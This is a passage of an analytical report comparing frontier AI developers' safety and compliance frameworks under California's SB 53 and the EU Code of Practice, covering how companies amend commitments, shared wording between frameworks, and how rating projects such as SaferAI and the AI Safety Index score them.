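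It is less clear whether Anthropic's compliance framework has a competitor clause. Zhu reproduces the framework's changelog and a passage on security testing, and neither mentions competitors, but a clause could appear elsewhere. If Gallagher is right that the framework attaches no binding mitigations to its risk tiers, such a clause would have little to relax.

### Who may rewrite the framework

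A developer that finds a commitment inconvenient can also change the text. Section 7 of OpenAI's compliance framework, which sets out the procedure for doing so, begins with a promise to keep the document "state-of-the-art" and up to date with the company's "policies and procedures". The first part of this promise should push OpenAI towards better practices, but the second means that the document follows what the company does. If OpenAI stopped using a test, the second part would be a reason to delete the test from the framework.

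Under Section 7.1, those who can propose updates include the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety and preparedness, the General Counsel and executive leadership. OpenAI's legal team oversees the process and decides which updates are required. The company presents material updates "for oversight" to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland. Although the heading mentions an approval process, the section does not specify who approves an update or give either body a veto.

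The grounds for an update are broad. Under section 7.2, OpenAI's legal function considers changes in law, model capabilities, mitigations and industry practice, as well as incidents affecting the industry. OpenAI doesn't promise that an update will preserve the existing level of protection. Under the same section, if OpenAI finds it has not followed the framework, it will draft and carry out a remediation plan for the purposes of the European Code of Practice, and "update the FGF as appropriate" (FGF is its abbreviation for the framework). Such an update could add a safeguard or rewrite the commitment that OpenAI failed to keep.

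Anthropic's voluntary policy has tighter rules for changes. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementation, propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. For material updates to their compliance frameworks, both companies promise a changelog with justifications within 30 days, in line with SB 53's duty to justify modifications. The public may therefore learn of a change to Anthropic's voluntary policy sooner than of a change to the text that California can enforce.

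Zhu's account of section 7.1 of Anthropic's compliance framework covers this notice period but not who approves a change. The changelog better indicates why the framework is revised. The table below pairs each revised version of the compliance framework with the voluntary policy revision that shortly preceded it.

| Voluntary policy | Compliance framework | Gap | Connection between them |
|---|---|---|---|
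| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | 1.1, 2 March 2026 | 6 days | Both revise risk thresholds; the changelog entry does not mention the voluntary policy |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | 1.2, 8 June 2026 | 13 days | Both revise the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, with the same explanation |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | 2, 24 July 2026 | 16 days | The entry says that it aligns the threshold for automated AI research with the voluntary policy |

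The connection in March is inferred only from the timing, but Anthropic states the July one outright. So at least some of the thresholds in the enforceable document come from the voluntary one. This may be reassuring, because the board has to approve changes to the voluntary policy. But if Anthropic weakens a threshold in the voluntary policy, the weaker version can enter the binding text within weeks.

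An older episode shows how a developer can amend its rules to match its practice. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its policy, and that some evaluations were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy described. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic said that the short interval had led to rushed, lower-quality testing, and that available techniques could not predict the margin with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, and Anthropic was open about the lapses. If the policy had been legally enforceable, the amendment would presumably not have excused evaluations that were already late, but a company that expected to miss a deadline could extend it first.

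Amendments can also make a policy stricter. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework while strengthening its monitoring and adding safeguards earlier in development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, dates the news to 18 August 2026. The rewrite may remove Section 4.3, the competitor clause.

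The rewrite may have come later than OpenAI intended. In the April 2025 text, the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached "Critical" capability, the level that creates a new kind of threat without a ready precedent. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and the announcement still linked to the April 2025 update. If OpenAI had not yet finished the new version, it missed its own expectation but did not break a promise, since "expect" is on the second rung of the obligation ladder.

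Gallagher counts the lack of any barrier to weakening commitments among the main gaps in the current laws. GovAI welcomes Anthropic's continued revision of its policy, because it doesn't think current frameworks will remain fit for purpose as capabilities grow. The two views are compatible, since a developer could remain free to update its framework but announce any weakening a month before it took effect. Anthropic's policy comes closest to a barrier in its terms for the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve it. This addresses the right problem, but "strive to avoid" is weak wording, and Anthropic says the goals "are not hard commitments".

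### Promises outside the enforceable text

Which document a developer puts a commitment in can matter more than any exception or amendment. OpenAI says its compliance framework is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", while its Preparedness Framework describes its own approach, including practices that go beyond those requirements. It says the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", but SB 53 probably makes only the compliance framework enforceable.

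OpenAI's rule for models with the most dangerous cyber capabilities shows what this leaves out. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risks of a model at the Critical level during development as well as before release. The rule matters because a model that can break into well-protected systems on its own could do damage from inside the company, or after someone steals it.

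The compliance framework assigns much the same capability to cyber Tier 3. A model reaches that tier if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention. OpenAI describes Astra in very similar terms. But the compliance framework does not attach the same consequence to the tier.

| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Compliance framework |
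|---|---|---|
| Level | Critical | Tier 3 |
| Before deployment | Safeguards must sufficiently minimize the risk | No deployment while risk exceeds "acceptable levels" |
| During development | Safeguards must sufficiently minimize the risk | No equivalent rule, but general security controls apply |
| If a rival lacks safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its own, on conditions | No provision |

The general security controls have some value because an official could try to enforce them while a model was still in training. They include encrypting the weights of unreleased models and running models in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to the outside. But there is no broader duty to have enough protection for a model this dangerous before continuing to develop it.

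A lawyer might argue that section 2.5 implies that duty. OpenAI writes there that a model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development and internal use", which suggests that a model with unacceptable risk may not be. But the section explicitly says that such a model "is not deployed" and includes no similar ban on developing it further or using it internally. A court could reasonably conclude that OpenAI left out that ban on purpose. The lawyer's argument is also weaker because the framework only partly covers internal use.

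OpenAI acted cautiously despite the omission. The Free Press Journal reports that the company paused a significant number of Astra-related research workloads until they could meet a tougher security standard, and kept its largest planned frontier training run on hold. Its voluntary policy may have influenced these decisions, or may only have matched what the company already wanted to do. But if OpenAI had continued without adequate safeguards, California would have had little in the compliance framework to enforce.

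The voluntary promise was also not very firm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. If the sentence had been copied into the compliance framework, officials would therefore have known when to intervene, but they would have had no clear way to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

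Similarly, unless the compliance framework repeats Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead, Anthropic could break that promise without violating the Act.

However, Anthropic's enforceable compliance framework covers more categories of risk than its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments, the policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The compliance framework also covers cyber offence, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation. But for the risks that both documents cover, the more demanding promises may be in the voluntary policy and so not legally enforceable.

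Gallagher sees the split as a way to minimise what the law can enforce, and warns that if the developer with the strongest reputation for safety does this, the rest of the industry will follow. The companies give more ordinary reasons. Anthropic says it wants to keep its voluntary policy focused on the measures it considers most central, rather than expand it to cover every legal obligation. It also uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms such as existential threats, rather than adopting a statutory definition. OpenAI similarly says that its Preparedness Framework may define the term differently from the law and does not depend on legal thresholds for computing power.

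Another argument, which the companies do not make, is that lawyers would probably remove the more ambitious parts of a voluntary policy if everything in it became enforceable. The public would then lose a useful account of what the company thinks safety requires. Anthropic's table of recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot follow alone, might not exist under such a rule.

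These are good reasons to have two documents, but they do not explain why a promise OpenAI intends to keep regardless of its competitors should appear only in the voluntary one. OpenAI could copy its rule on safeguards during development into the compliance framework and still use the Preparedness Framework for broader definitions and newer ideas. It would then give up the freedom to break the rule without legal consequences, at least until it next amended the compliance framework.

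## Text shared between developers and copied from the laws

Developers took definitions and deadlines in their frameworks from the two laws. xAI's latest framework also contains whole sentences that OpenAI had published a month earlier.

Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of the frameworks' wording. METR's *Common Elements* report comes closest. It sets excerpts from twelve developers' policies beside passages from the Code of Practice and SB 53, but compares the topics they cover rather than their wording. For example, METR counts nine policies with capability thresholds and twelve with some form of accountability. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) likewise matches companies' practices to the Code's measures.

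METR also wrote in December 2025 that each voluntary policy "reflects a distinct approach to AI risk management". This seems less true of the texts that companies have since written with the laws in mind.

### Definitions and deadlines from the laws

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code requires developers to always assess four risks. OpenAI's compliance framework covers the same four. METR's example framework restates the Code's definitions, so readers can easily compare them with OpenAI's and see what OpenAI kept.

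| Risk | What OpenAI kept | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Almost everything | "This includes" became "such as by" |
| Cyber offence | Large-scale attacks, lower barriers to entry, greater impact | The same phrase |
| Loss of control | Inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Replaced the Code's list of sources with evasion of control and crimes, as in SB 53 |
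| Harmful manipulation | "Strategic distortion" of human behaviour | Dropped beliefs and "high-stakes decision-makers"; added influence operations and election interference |

The CBRN definitions share 30 consecutive words. Under Zhu's coding rules, the change to "such as" would turn a guaranteed list into an illustrative one, but OpenAI probably made the change only to join two sentences.

OpenAI's definition of loss of control combines wording from both laws. The framework's section on risk tiers uses the Code's list of sources again, but leaves out self-replication, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking, and mentions self-improvement twice. The repetition looks like hurried editing, but the omissions narrow the description of a risk that the company must assess.

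OpenAI's figures come from SB 53, but OpenAI refers to "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion of property damage or losses from a single incident, whereas the Act counts deaths and serious injuries together. An attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would therefore meet the Act's threshold but not OpenAI's. The difference probably has little legal effect, because OpenAI gives the figures as an example of severe harm and says that its term "systemic risks" includes catastrophic risks under the Act. New York's RAISE Act defines catastrophic risk the same way as SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), so developers that restate either law will produce matching text.

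The two laws also explain why Anthropic and OpenAI both promise, in section 7.1 of their frameworks, a changelog with justifications within 30 days. The justification and the deadline come from SB 53, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) summarises it, and the changelog comes from the Code. Zhu therefore slightly overstates the match in describing Anthropic's version as almost verbatim from the Act. Two companies that separately combined the same two laws would write roughly this sentence, so the resemblance is poor evidence that either copied the other.

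Even some of OpenAI's more specific wording is borrowed. Its three conditions for not updating a report on a model closely follow conditions that METR lists among the Code's requirements, but OpenAI's first condition is looser. METR's version requires the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what it can do, what it tends to do, and what tools and access it has) to be unchanged. OpenAI mentions only capabilities, and only "material" changes to them. A model that had only gained access to new tools could therefore fall within OpenAI's exception but not METR's, although OpenAI separately lists riskier integrations as a reason to update.

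Copying can also make a framework stronger. OpenAI took its descriptions of the two higher biological and chemical tiers almost word for word from the "High" and "Critical" levels of its Preparedness Framework. This put definitions that OpenAI had adopted voluntarily into the text that California can enforce.

### xAI's passage on accepting risk

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises Measure 4.2 of the Code as a duty to base decisions about development, release and use on whether systemic risks are acceptable. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) applies the same test to "the development, the making available on the market, and/or the use" of a model. "Making available on the market" is a term from EU product law, so a Californian company would be unlikely to choose it unprompted.

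But xAI did not copy the rule's substantive requirement. Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. xAI's public framework contains no tiers, though the AI Office may have a fuller text.

Six sentences in xAI's framework closely resemble section 2.3 of OpenAI's. They appear between two passages in the Code's style. In the table, a hyphenated term counts as one word.

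| xAI's sentence, in summary | Words | Longest run shared with OpenAI | What xAI changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations determine whether risks are within acceptable levels | 22 | 8 | "Science-backed" became "rigorous" |
| Residual risk depends on the possible harm and the safeguards | 31 | 31 | Nothing |
| xAI reviews the risk tiers and adds safety margins | 22 | 22 | Nothing |
| xAI considers further evidence on whether a model has reached a threshold | 26 | 26 | Cut the end of OpenAI's sentence |
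| The results help to settle whether it has | 10 | 4 | Reworded |
| The final decision reflects an overall judgement | 23 | 3 | "Holistic" became "overall" |

The second and third sentences form an unbroken run of 53 words. With the fourth, they make up 79 of the passage's 134 words (59%), and xAI added nothing of substance here.

A shared run of 53 words practically rules out coincidence, but it doesn't show who wrote the words first. xAI probably copied OpenAI, since its framework took effect a month after OpenAI published its own, but both could have used a draft from the same outside lawyers. The passage's third sentence makes direct copying more likely, because it refers to risk tiers, which appear in the next section of OpenAI's framework but are missing from xAI's.

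The count is a poor measure of how similar the meanings are. xAI's last sentence conveys nearly the same idea as OpenAI's, yet they share no run longer than three words. In the fourth sentence, every word of xAI's text matches, but xAI has dropped the last seven words of OpenAI's version, which mention expert consultations and third-party evaluations, the most demanding evidence on OpenAI's list. The 59% figure also doesn't describe the two documents as a whole, because this passage is one of their closest matches.

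xAI adds more of its own elsewhere. Its section on safety mitigations begins with 22 consecutive words from OpenAI's equivalent section, some of which have a common source in the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) summarises Measure 5.1 as requiring "appropriate" mitigations for systemic risks "stemming from the model". xAI then extends the sentence with three categories of model behaviour: vulnerability to abuse, worrying tendencies such as deception, and capabilities with both harmful and harmless uses. These categories were already in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025).

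xAI's governance section consists of two sentences that are nearly identical to OpenAI's. OpenAI also states which of its companies is responsible for complying with each law and which board oversees systemic risk in the EU, but xAI does not name anyone responsible for either.

### Incidents, outside experts and manipulation

On incident response, the two companies share phrases more than whole sentences. Both say they will, "if necessary, take action to mitigate and contain incidents", and will report to the authorities "within the required deadlines". Neither states the deadlines, but METR's example framework does. It gives a developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The companies must meet the deadlines whether or not they state them, so the public loses little from the omission. xAI also describes some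 measures specific to its business, such as monitoring public comments on the social media platform X, and says it may shut down a system temporarily.

The differences are greater on outside experts. METR's draft commits the developer to seeking independent external assessment of every identified systemic risk unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. A developer that could not find qualified evaluators would have to increase its safety margin. Neither company adopted this wording. OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside input. xAI has no section on the subject and mentions expert interviews and panels only as ways to gather background information. If xAI relies on this text in California, it has arguably left out one of SB 53's ten required subjects.

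The companies say least about harmful manipulation. OpenAI defines the risk but calls its approach exploratory. In March 2026, Anthropic added tiers for it that its changelog calls "nascent". xAI names manipulation as one of its four main risks but explains how it addresses only the other three. According to METR's December 2025 comparison, none of these three companies' voluntary policies covered manipulation, though Google DeepMind's did. The Code probably led the three to add manipulation before they had settled on a method.

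### Why the texts are alike

The examples suggest three causes of shared wording: developers restate the law, borrow from a template or another company, or have nothing specific to report. More than one cause can apply, and readers often can't tell which from the wording alone.

If developers are restating the law, their text should match the law at least as closely as it matches their competitors' text. A researcher could test this by removing every passage that matches the Code or SB 53 and counting the overlap between developers in what remains. This would remove most of OpenAI's CBRN definition, but probably not the 53 words on residual risk. The researcher would also need to date each phrase because, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes, legislation uses the companies' frameworks as a source.

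Borrowed text tends to show signs of copying, such as a reference to tiers that the framework doesn't contain or a credit to the wrong source. xAI attributes the terminology in its list of risks to the Code in a footnote. But its description of CBRN risk shares 17 consecutive words with Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as quoted by METR, and the Code's definition is worded differently.

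The use of templates is harder to trace. xAI's methods for monitoring released models appear in the same order as in METR's example, from user feedback and anonymous reporting channels to software repositories, known malware and social media. METR released its text into the public domain for developers to use, but drew it mainly from the Code, so xAI could have used either. The Code's signatories also meet in a European Commission taskforce. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that participants at one meeting considered combining companies' forecasts into an industry view. Such discussions could also lead to common wording. Drafts and correspondence would show where the wording came from, but outsiders rarely see them.

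Developers may copy text because they have nothing specific to report, which is the most serious explanation and the hardest to establish. METR's example has bracketed placeholders for the developer's own reasoning, such as a justification for when it tests. If a framework keeps the general text without supplying these details, the developer may have no practice to describe, or it may have a detailed one that it doesn't want to make legally binding.

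The public evidence supports the explanation that xAI borrowed its passage on risk acceptance, but doesn't show whether xAI had a practice of its own to describe. Internal records from before a release would show whether it had risk tiers and had reviewed them. Without tiers, xAI could not have carried out the review that the borrowed sentence describes.

### The case for standard wording

Some uniformity is desirable. The California legislature asked for standardised reporting, and the law firm Fisher Phillips says in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* that the bill followed a state policy blueprint that favoured "standardized disclosures over prescriptive controls". Developers have asked for something similar. Anthropic wants federal law to establish a minimum set of flexible standards, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic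 Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists "comparable transparency reports" among the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework.

If companies share a definition of "loss of control", readers can compare their tests and safeguards without first working out whether they address the same risk. Copying a legal definition also reduces the chance that a company will quietly narrow it, as OpenAI's figure for fatalities appears to do.

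This argument is much stronger for definitions and headings than for descriptions of what companies do. A standard form is useful because every company answers the same questions, but the answers should differ where the practices differ. A reader who compared only the sentences on residual risk would conclude that OpenAI and xAI assess it in the same way, but only OpenAI has published the tiers that both companies say they review.

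But standard wording can be specific. METR's example includes a cyber tier that a model reaches when it can solve, with 50% reliability, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The example pairs this tier with security against model theft and identity checks for users who want the model's advanced cyber capabilities. METR does not claim these safeguards would be sufficient, and developers may prefer another measure. Still, if several companies copied the tier word for word, readers could compare their models directly.

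## How rating projects score vague commitments

Close reading shows how a single clause works, but comparing a dozen developers this way is slow. Several organisations instead score or grade whole frameworks. The results are easy to compare but harder to interpret, because vague wording is only one of several things that lower a score.

The most detailed scores come from Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French risk-management nonprofit. They assessed the twelve developers that had kept their Seoul summit pledge to publish a framework. Their 65 criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it, reducing risks with safeguards, and governing the whole process. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so full marks represent the standard expected in a mature, dangerous industry.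 No AI company currently meets that standard.

### From wording to a number

For each criterion, the researchers drew up a checklist and gave every framework one of seven marks: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A developer gets 0% for not mentioning the subject, 25% for addressing it in part with sparse detail, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for meeting the highest possible standard. The marks are closer together at the ends of the scale, partly because the researchers wanted to distinguish a bare mention from no mention.

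One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed every score for consistency between companies, and the team went over the scores until few disagreements remained. The team published more than 100,000 words of reasoning, with quotations, so readers can challenge any score. But the reviewers started from a colleague's scores, so their agreement doesn't show that a separate team would have reached the same ones.

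The researchers mark down vague wording by varying amounts. They score "we may consider" lower than "we will" because they think a framework should let outsiders know, before a danger appears, what a company will do. On some criteria, a company can make up for soft wording by letting outside auditors check its practice. Companies also lose marks for conditions tied to competitors. One criterion is whether a developer has shown that its safeguards would keep risk within its own limits. A comparison with other companies' limits does not satisfy it. Anthropic scored 10% on this criterion and OpenAI 25%. Both had competitor clauses, but they also lost marks for offering little justification of any kind.

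### Amazon's promise not to deploy

One of the 65 criteria concerns what a company will do if it cannot make a model safe enough. For full marks, the company must commit to pausing until its safeguards meet the required standard, and explain how it would pause before the risk became unacceptable and how it would withdraw a model already in use.

Amazon writes in its framework that "we will not deploy the model until we have implemented appropriate safeguards", with some variations elsewhere. The researchers give Amazon credit for this, but score it only 25%. They point out that Amazon never commits to stopping development, and that some passages rule out only public deployment, so Amazon might still use the model internally.

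That mark is then weighted at three levels. The criterion makes up 20% of its subsection, the subsection makes up 65% of the risk analysis group, and the group makes up 25% of the total. The criterion is therefore worth 3.25 points out of 100, of which Amazon earns about 0.8. Full marks on it would have raised Amazon's overall score from 18% to about 20%.

Four other developers did better on the same criterion:

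| Developer | Commitment, in summary | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Halts further development at the Critical level, but does not address withdrawing a released model | 50% |
| Anthropic | Pauses training of more capable models, with weaker wording on deployment | 50% |
| Meta | Stops development if mitigations fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat | 50% |
| xAI | "May temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable" | 50% |
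| Amazon | Will not deploy without safeguards, but makes no promise to stop development | 25% |

Amazon's "will not" is on the top rung of the obligation ladder and xAI's "may" is on the third, yet xAI gets twice the marks. The researchers call xAI's commitment "heavily hedged", but presumably gave it credit for describing a more drastic step. This is defensible if the aim is to judge risk management as a whole, but the mark doesn't show which company has bound itself more firmly. Separate marks for what a commitment covers and how firmly it binds would have shown this.

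Google DeepMind's marks raise a similar problem. Stelling and colleagues say that its discretionary phrase "may be updated if deemed necessary" lowered its score for monitoring whether safeguards still work. Yet most of its competitors had hardly committed to such monitoring. DeepMind's 50% was still the joint highest mark on that criterion, and the researchers quote the same phrase as the most explicit reference to such monitoring.

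### What the twelve frameworks scored

Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. The median was 18%, and eight of the twelve scored 20% or less.

Stelling and colleagues call risk analysis and evaluation the weakest area, since ten companies score below 22% there. The median for identifying risks is actually a point lower, at 16%, but risk analysis has the poorest best practices. On several criteria almost nobody scores anything:

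- Nine companies get zero for looking for kinds of risk that they do not already know about, and the other three get 10% or less.
- None defines the risk it would tolerate by combining a probability with a severity.
- None commits to letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference.
- The median for measures against loss of control is 6%.

The second gap is in defining tolerable risk, which phrases such as "acceptable levels" leave open. Every company scores below 25% on this, so OpenAI is typical of the industry in leaving the subject out of its compliance framework.

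The researchers also estimated how high a company could score by copying its peers. Combining the highest mark any developer had received on each criterion gave 54%, three times the median score. Some developer has already written each of those provisions, which helps answer the argument that the field is too young for anything better.

In governance, the combined best practices would score an estimated 75%, against a median of 20%. The researchers suggest that companies could adopt many of these practices now, since banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors. The combined score for risk analysis is only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well. Vague wording about who may approve a release is therefore harder to excuse than vague wording about the probability of a catastrophe.

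A company might also be unable to keep all the promises it copied. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a developer outside the leading five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) scored highest. A company with less capable models may find it easier to promise strict controls because it has less reason to expect to need them.

One of those outside developers, G42, is based in the United Arab Emirates and came third with 24%. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. G42 has the highest marks for a management risk committee and for external audits, so the conflict of interest could have inflated the estimate as well as G42's own rank. But leaving G42 out would lower the combined score only slightly, from 54% to about 52% on the published weights.

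### Which versions the scores describe

Most of these scores are for texts that the companies have since replaced. The table covers the six developers whose documents appear at the start of this report. Its last column comes from the summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute grades companies from A to F.

| Developer | Text scored by Stelling and colleagues | Score | Newer version | Index grade for safety framework |
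|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | 34% | 3.4, July 2026 | B- |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | 33% | Rewrite under way in August 2026 | C+ |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 21% | Version 2, 2026 | C- |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | 20% | 3.1, 2026 | C |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 18% | 2026 edition | Not graded |
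| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | 16% | June 2026 | D |

All six scored texts are voluntary policies from before SB 53 took effect. The researchers could have scored Anthropic's compliance framework, but they chose its Responsible Scaling Policy because the policy is more comprehensive. That is reasonable in a study of how well companies plan for risk, but it means that Anthropic's leading score is for a document that California probably cannot enforce and that Anthropic has since rewritten.

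SaferAI also publishes its ratings online, and the Future of Life Institute reports that SaferAI updated them in July 2026. The percentages above come from the earlier paper, so they reflect the ratings as of 2025.

Comparisons with SaferAI's older ratings also need care. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered the July 2025 round, which already used the 65 criteria. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in that round than in SaferAI's first one, in October 2024. But the first round counted everything a company published, including research papers and reports on individual models, whereas the later one counted only the frameworks. Some of the fall may therefore reflect this change, though the researchers also list revisions that lowered each company's score.

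### Grades from an expert panel

The summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including test results, safety incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Safety frameworks are one of the six areas, so they account for a sixth of a company's overall grade.

The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and gave it to seven outside experts in AI and governance. Each graded only the areas within their expertise and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades and did not publish the individual ones. Anthropic came first overall with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

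This method lets an expert recognise that a promise is hollow even if it satisfies every item on a checklist. But nobody outside the panel can trace a B- back to particular sentences, as a reader can with SaferAI's 25% for Amazon. The institute acknowledges a tension between giving experts this freedom and keeping the grades consistent.

An overall grade can also hide a change in wording, because other indicators can hold a company's average steady when its promises weaken. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the index's finding that companies had weakened important commitments. Anthropic was one of them, and the panel's first recommendation to it was to reverse its retreat, in version 3.0 of its framework, from its promises to pause. Yet Anthropic's overall grade was C+, the same as in the previous edition, announced in December in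 Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025).

Neither project measures compliance with the new laws. The institute gave the index's graders a summary of the relevant provisions in SB 53, the Code of Practice and two other state laws as background, but told them it was not a rubric. One indicator concerns the Code, but it covers only whether a company has signed it. Stelling and colleagues say their criteria resemble some of the Code's provisions and suggest that they could be adapted to assess compliance.

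The institute stopped collecting evidence six days after OpenAI published its compliance framework and 27 days before xAI's current framework took effect. xAI's D therefore does not reflect the new text.

### A catalogue without grades

METR, which introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, does not grade them in its *Common Elements* report. The versions it lists include Anthropic's 2.2 and Google DeepMind's 3.0, both of which Stelling and colleagues scored.

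METR's and SaferAI's methods can make the same documents look very different. Every policy in METR's catalogue has some form of accountability, but in SaferAI's ratings seven of the twelve companies score zero on internal audit and eight score zero on whether they have an executive risk officer.

A catalogue has no scoring weights to dispute, and it can't unfairly penalise a company for cautious wording. But readers have to decide for themselves whether a provision would bind the company.

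### Objections and the raters' replies

The results depend on the raters' choices. SaferAI gave its four groups of criteria equal weight, but someone who cared mainly about safeguards might not. Leaving out governance and weighting the other three groups equally would put OpenAI first with about 33% and lower Anthropic to 29%. G42 would drop from third to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. A single criterion can also affect which company ranks first. Anthropic received 100% for stating how often it tests its models, while OpenAI received 0%. That criterion is worth 1.25 points, slightly more than the one-point gap between their overall scores.

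The order of the top two therefore means little. The difference between Anthropic's 34% and Cohere's 8% is much harder to dismiss, because Anthropic scores higher in all four groups. Stelling and colleagues accept that the scoring involves judgement. Their main reply is that they publish the reasons for every mark, so a critic can change the marks or weights and recalculate.

Some of the marks look uneven. Amazon writes that it conducts evaluations "on an ongoing basis" and will repeat them before major updates, yet it gets zero for evaluation frequency, a mark that is supposed to mean a company has not mentioned the subject. Google DeepMind gets 10% for promising "regular" evaluations, although that wording is no more precise. The paper's appendix also mistakenly praises DeepMind for three named safety councils, even though the main text says that version 3.0 removed their names. Errors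 of this size would barely change a company's total score, but they matter to anyone who cites an individual mark.

A more serious objection is that scores based on documents reward companies for what they write rather than what they do. The researchers give xAI 75% for its commitment to tell the public about risks. They also note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The rubric can also reward a badly designed promise. A company could earn marks for a capability threshold that is too high to catch anything, or for hiring an auditor without the expertise to find problems.

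Stelling and colleagues concede all of this, but reply that a framework is a formal commitment to future practice, while a research paper may describe something the company did once. They also wanted to avoid favouring large companies that publish more. They say a low score means that the framework "taken at face value, likely describes inadequate risk management", but it does not show that the company manages risk badly in private.

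The index is meant to cover conduct, but it has the same difficulty. It relies mainly on public information and on a survey that five of the nine companies answered, and the institute says it must assume that official reports are truthful. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) sensibly describes the grades as more useful for comparing how vendors govern themselves than for ranking their products.

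Companies may also lose marks for being honest about uncertainty. Google DeepMind writes that its thresholds for misaligned AI are exploratory, so it attaches no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The researchers cite this passage to explain DeepMind's score of only 10% for defining a tolerable risk. A company that invented a confident threshold might have scored higher on this measure, even if the number had no scientific basis. Cohere explains that it leaves out some risks because the research on them is immature, and it gets 10% for justifying its exclusions.

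The rubric does reward some candour. DeepMind gets 50%, the highest mark, for recognising that its methods for controlling misaligned models rest on assumptions. Companies can also earn credit by admitting that their current methods are insufficient and setting out a plan to improve them. They therefore lose marks mostly for making the admission without a plan, which seems fair if outsiders are supposed to know what will happen next.

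Stelling and colleagues also say that flexible wording may suit a framework meant to help a company learn. It is a problem when regulators and the public use the framework to hold the company to account, and SB 53 gives it that second purpose. They acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but argue that this is the accountability frameworks are meant to provide. They may be right, but a good rating is unlikely to outweigh a lawyer's objection to the added liability. A company that copied Anthropic's promise on evaluation frequency into its compliance framework could gain at most 1.25 points under SaferAI's rubric, and would take on a new duty that California could enforce.

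### Where the raters agree

Both projects rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, and both rate xAI's framework poorly. But this agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the index takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also shared its underlying evidence. Only the graders are fully separate. The two scales are also hard to compare. Although the raters used the same four headings, one project gave Anthropic's policy 34% and the other gave that policy's successor a B-.

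The rating projects disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead, while the index puts DeepMind ahead both overall and on frameworks. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Stein-Perlman, shows a much larger gap, giving DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The SaferAI researchers explain that they count only explicit commitments, while other raters also consider research and model reports. They say Meta is more specific about how a threat might unfold and about monitoring released models. This explains the overall grades, but not the index's separate grade on frameworks, where DeepMind still leads with a C to Meta's C-. The index's panel may have judged newer versions of the frameworks or given more weight to other parts of the text.

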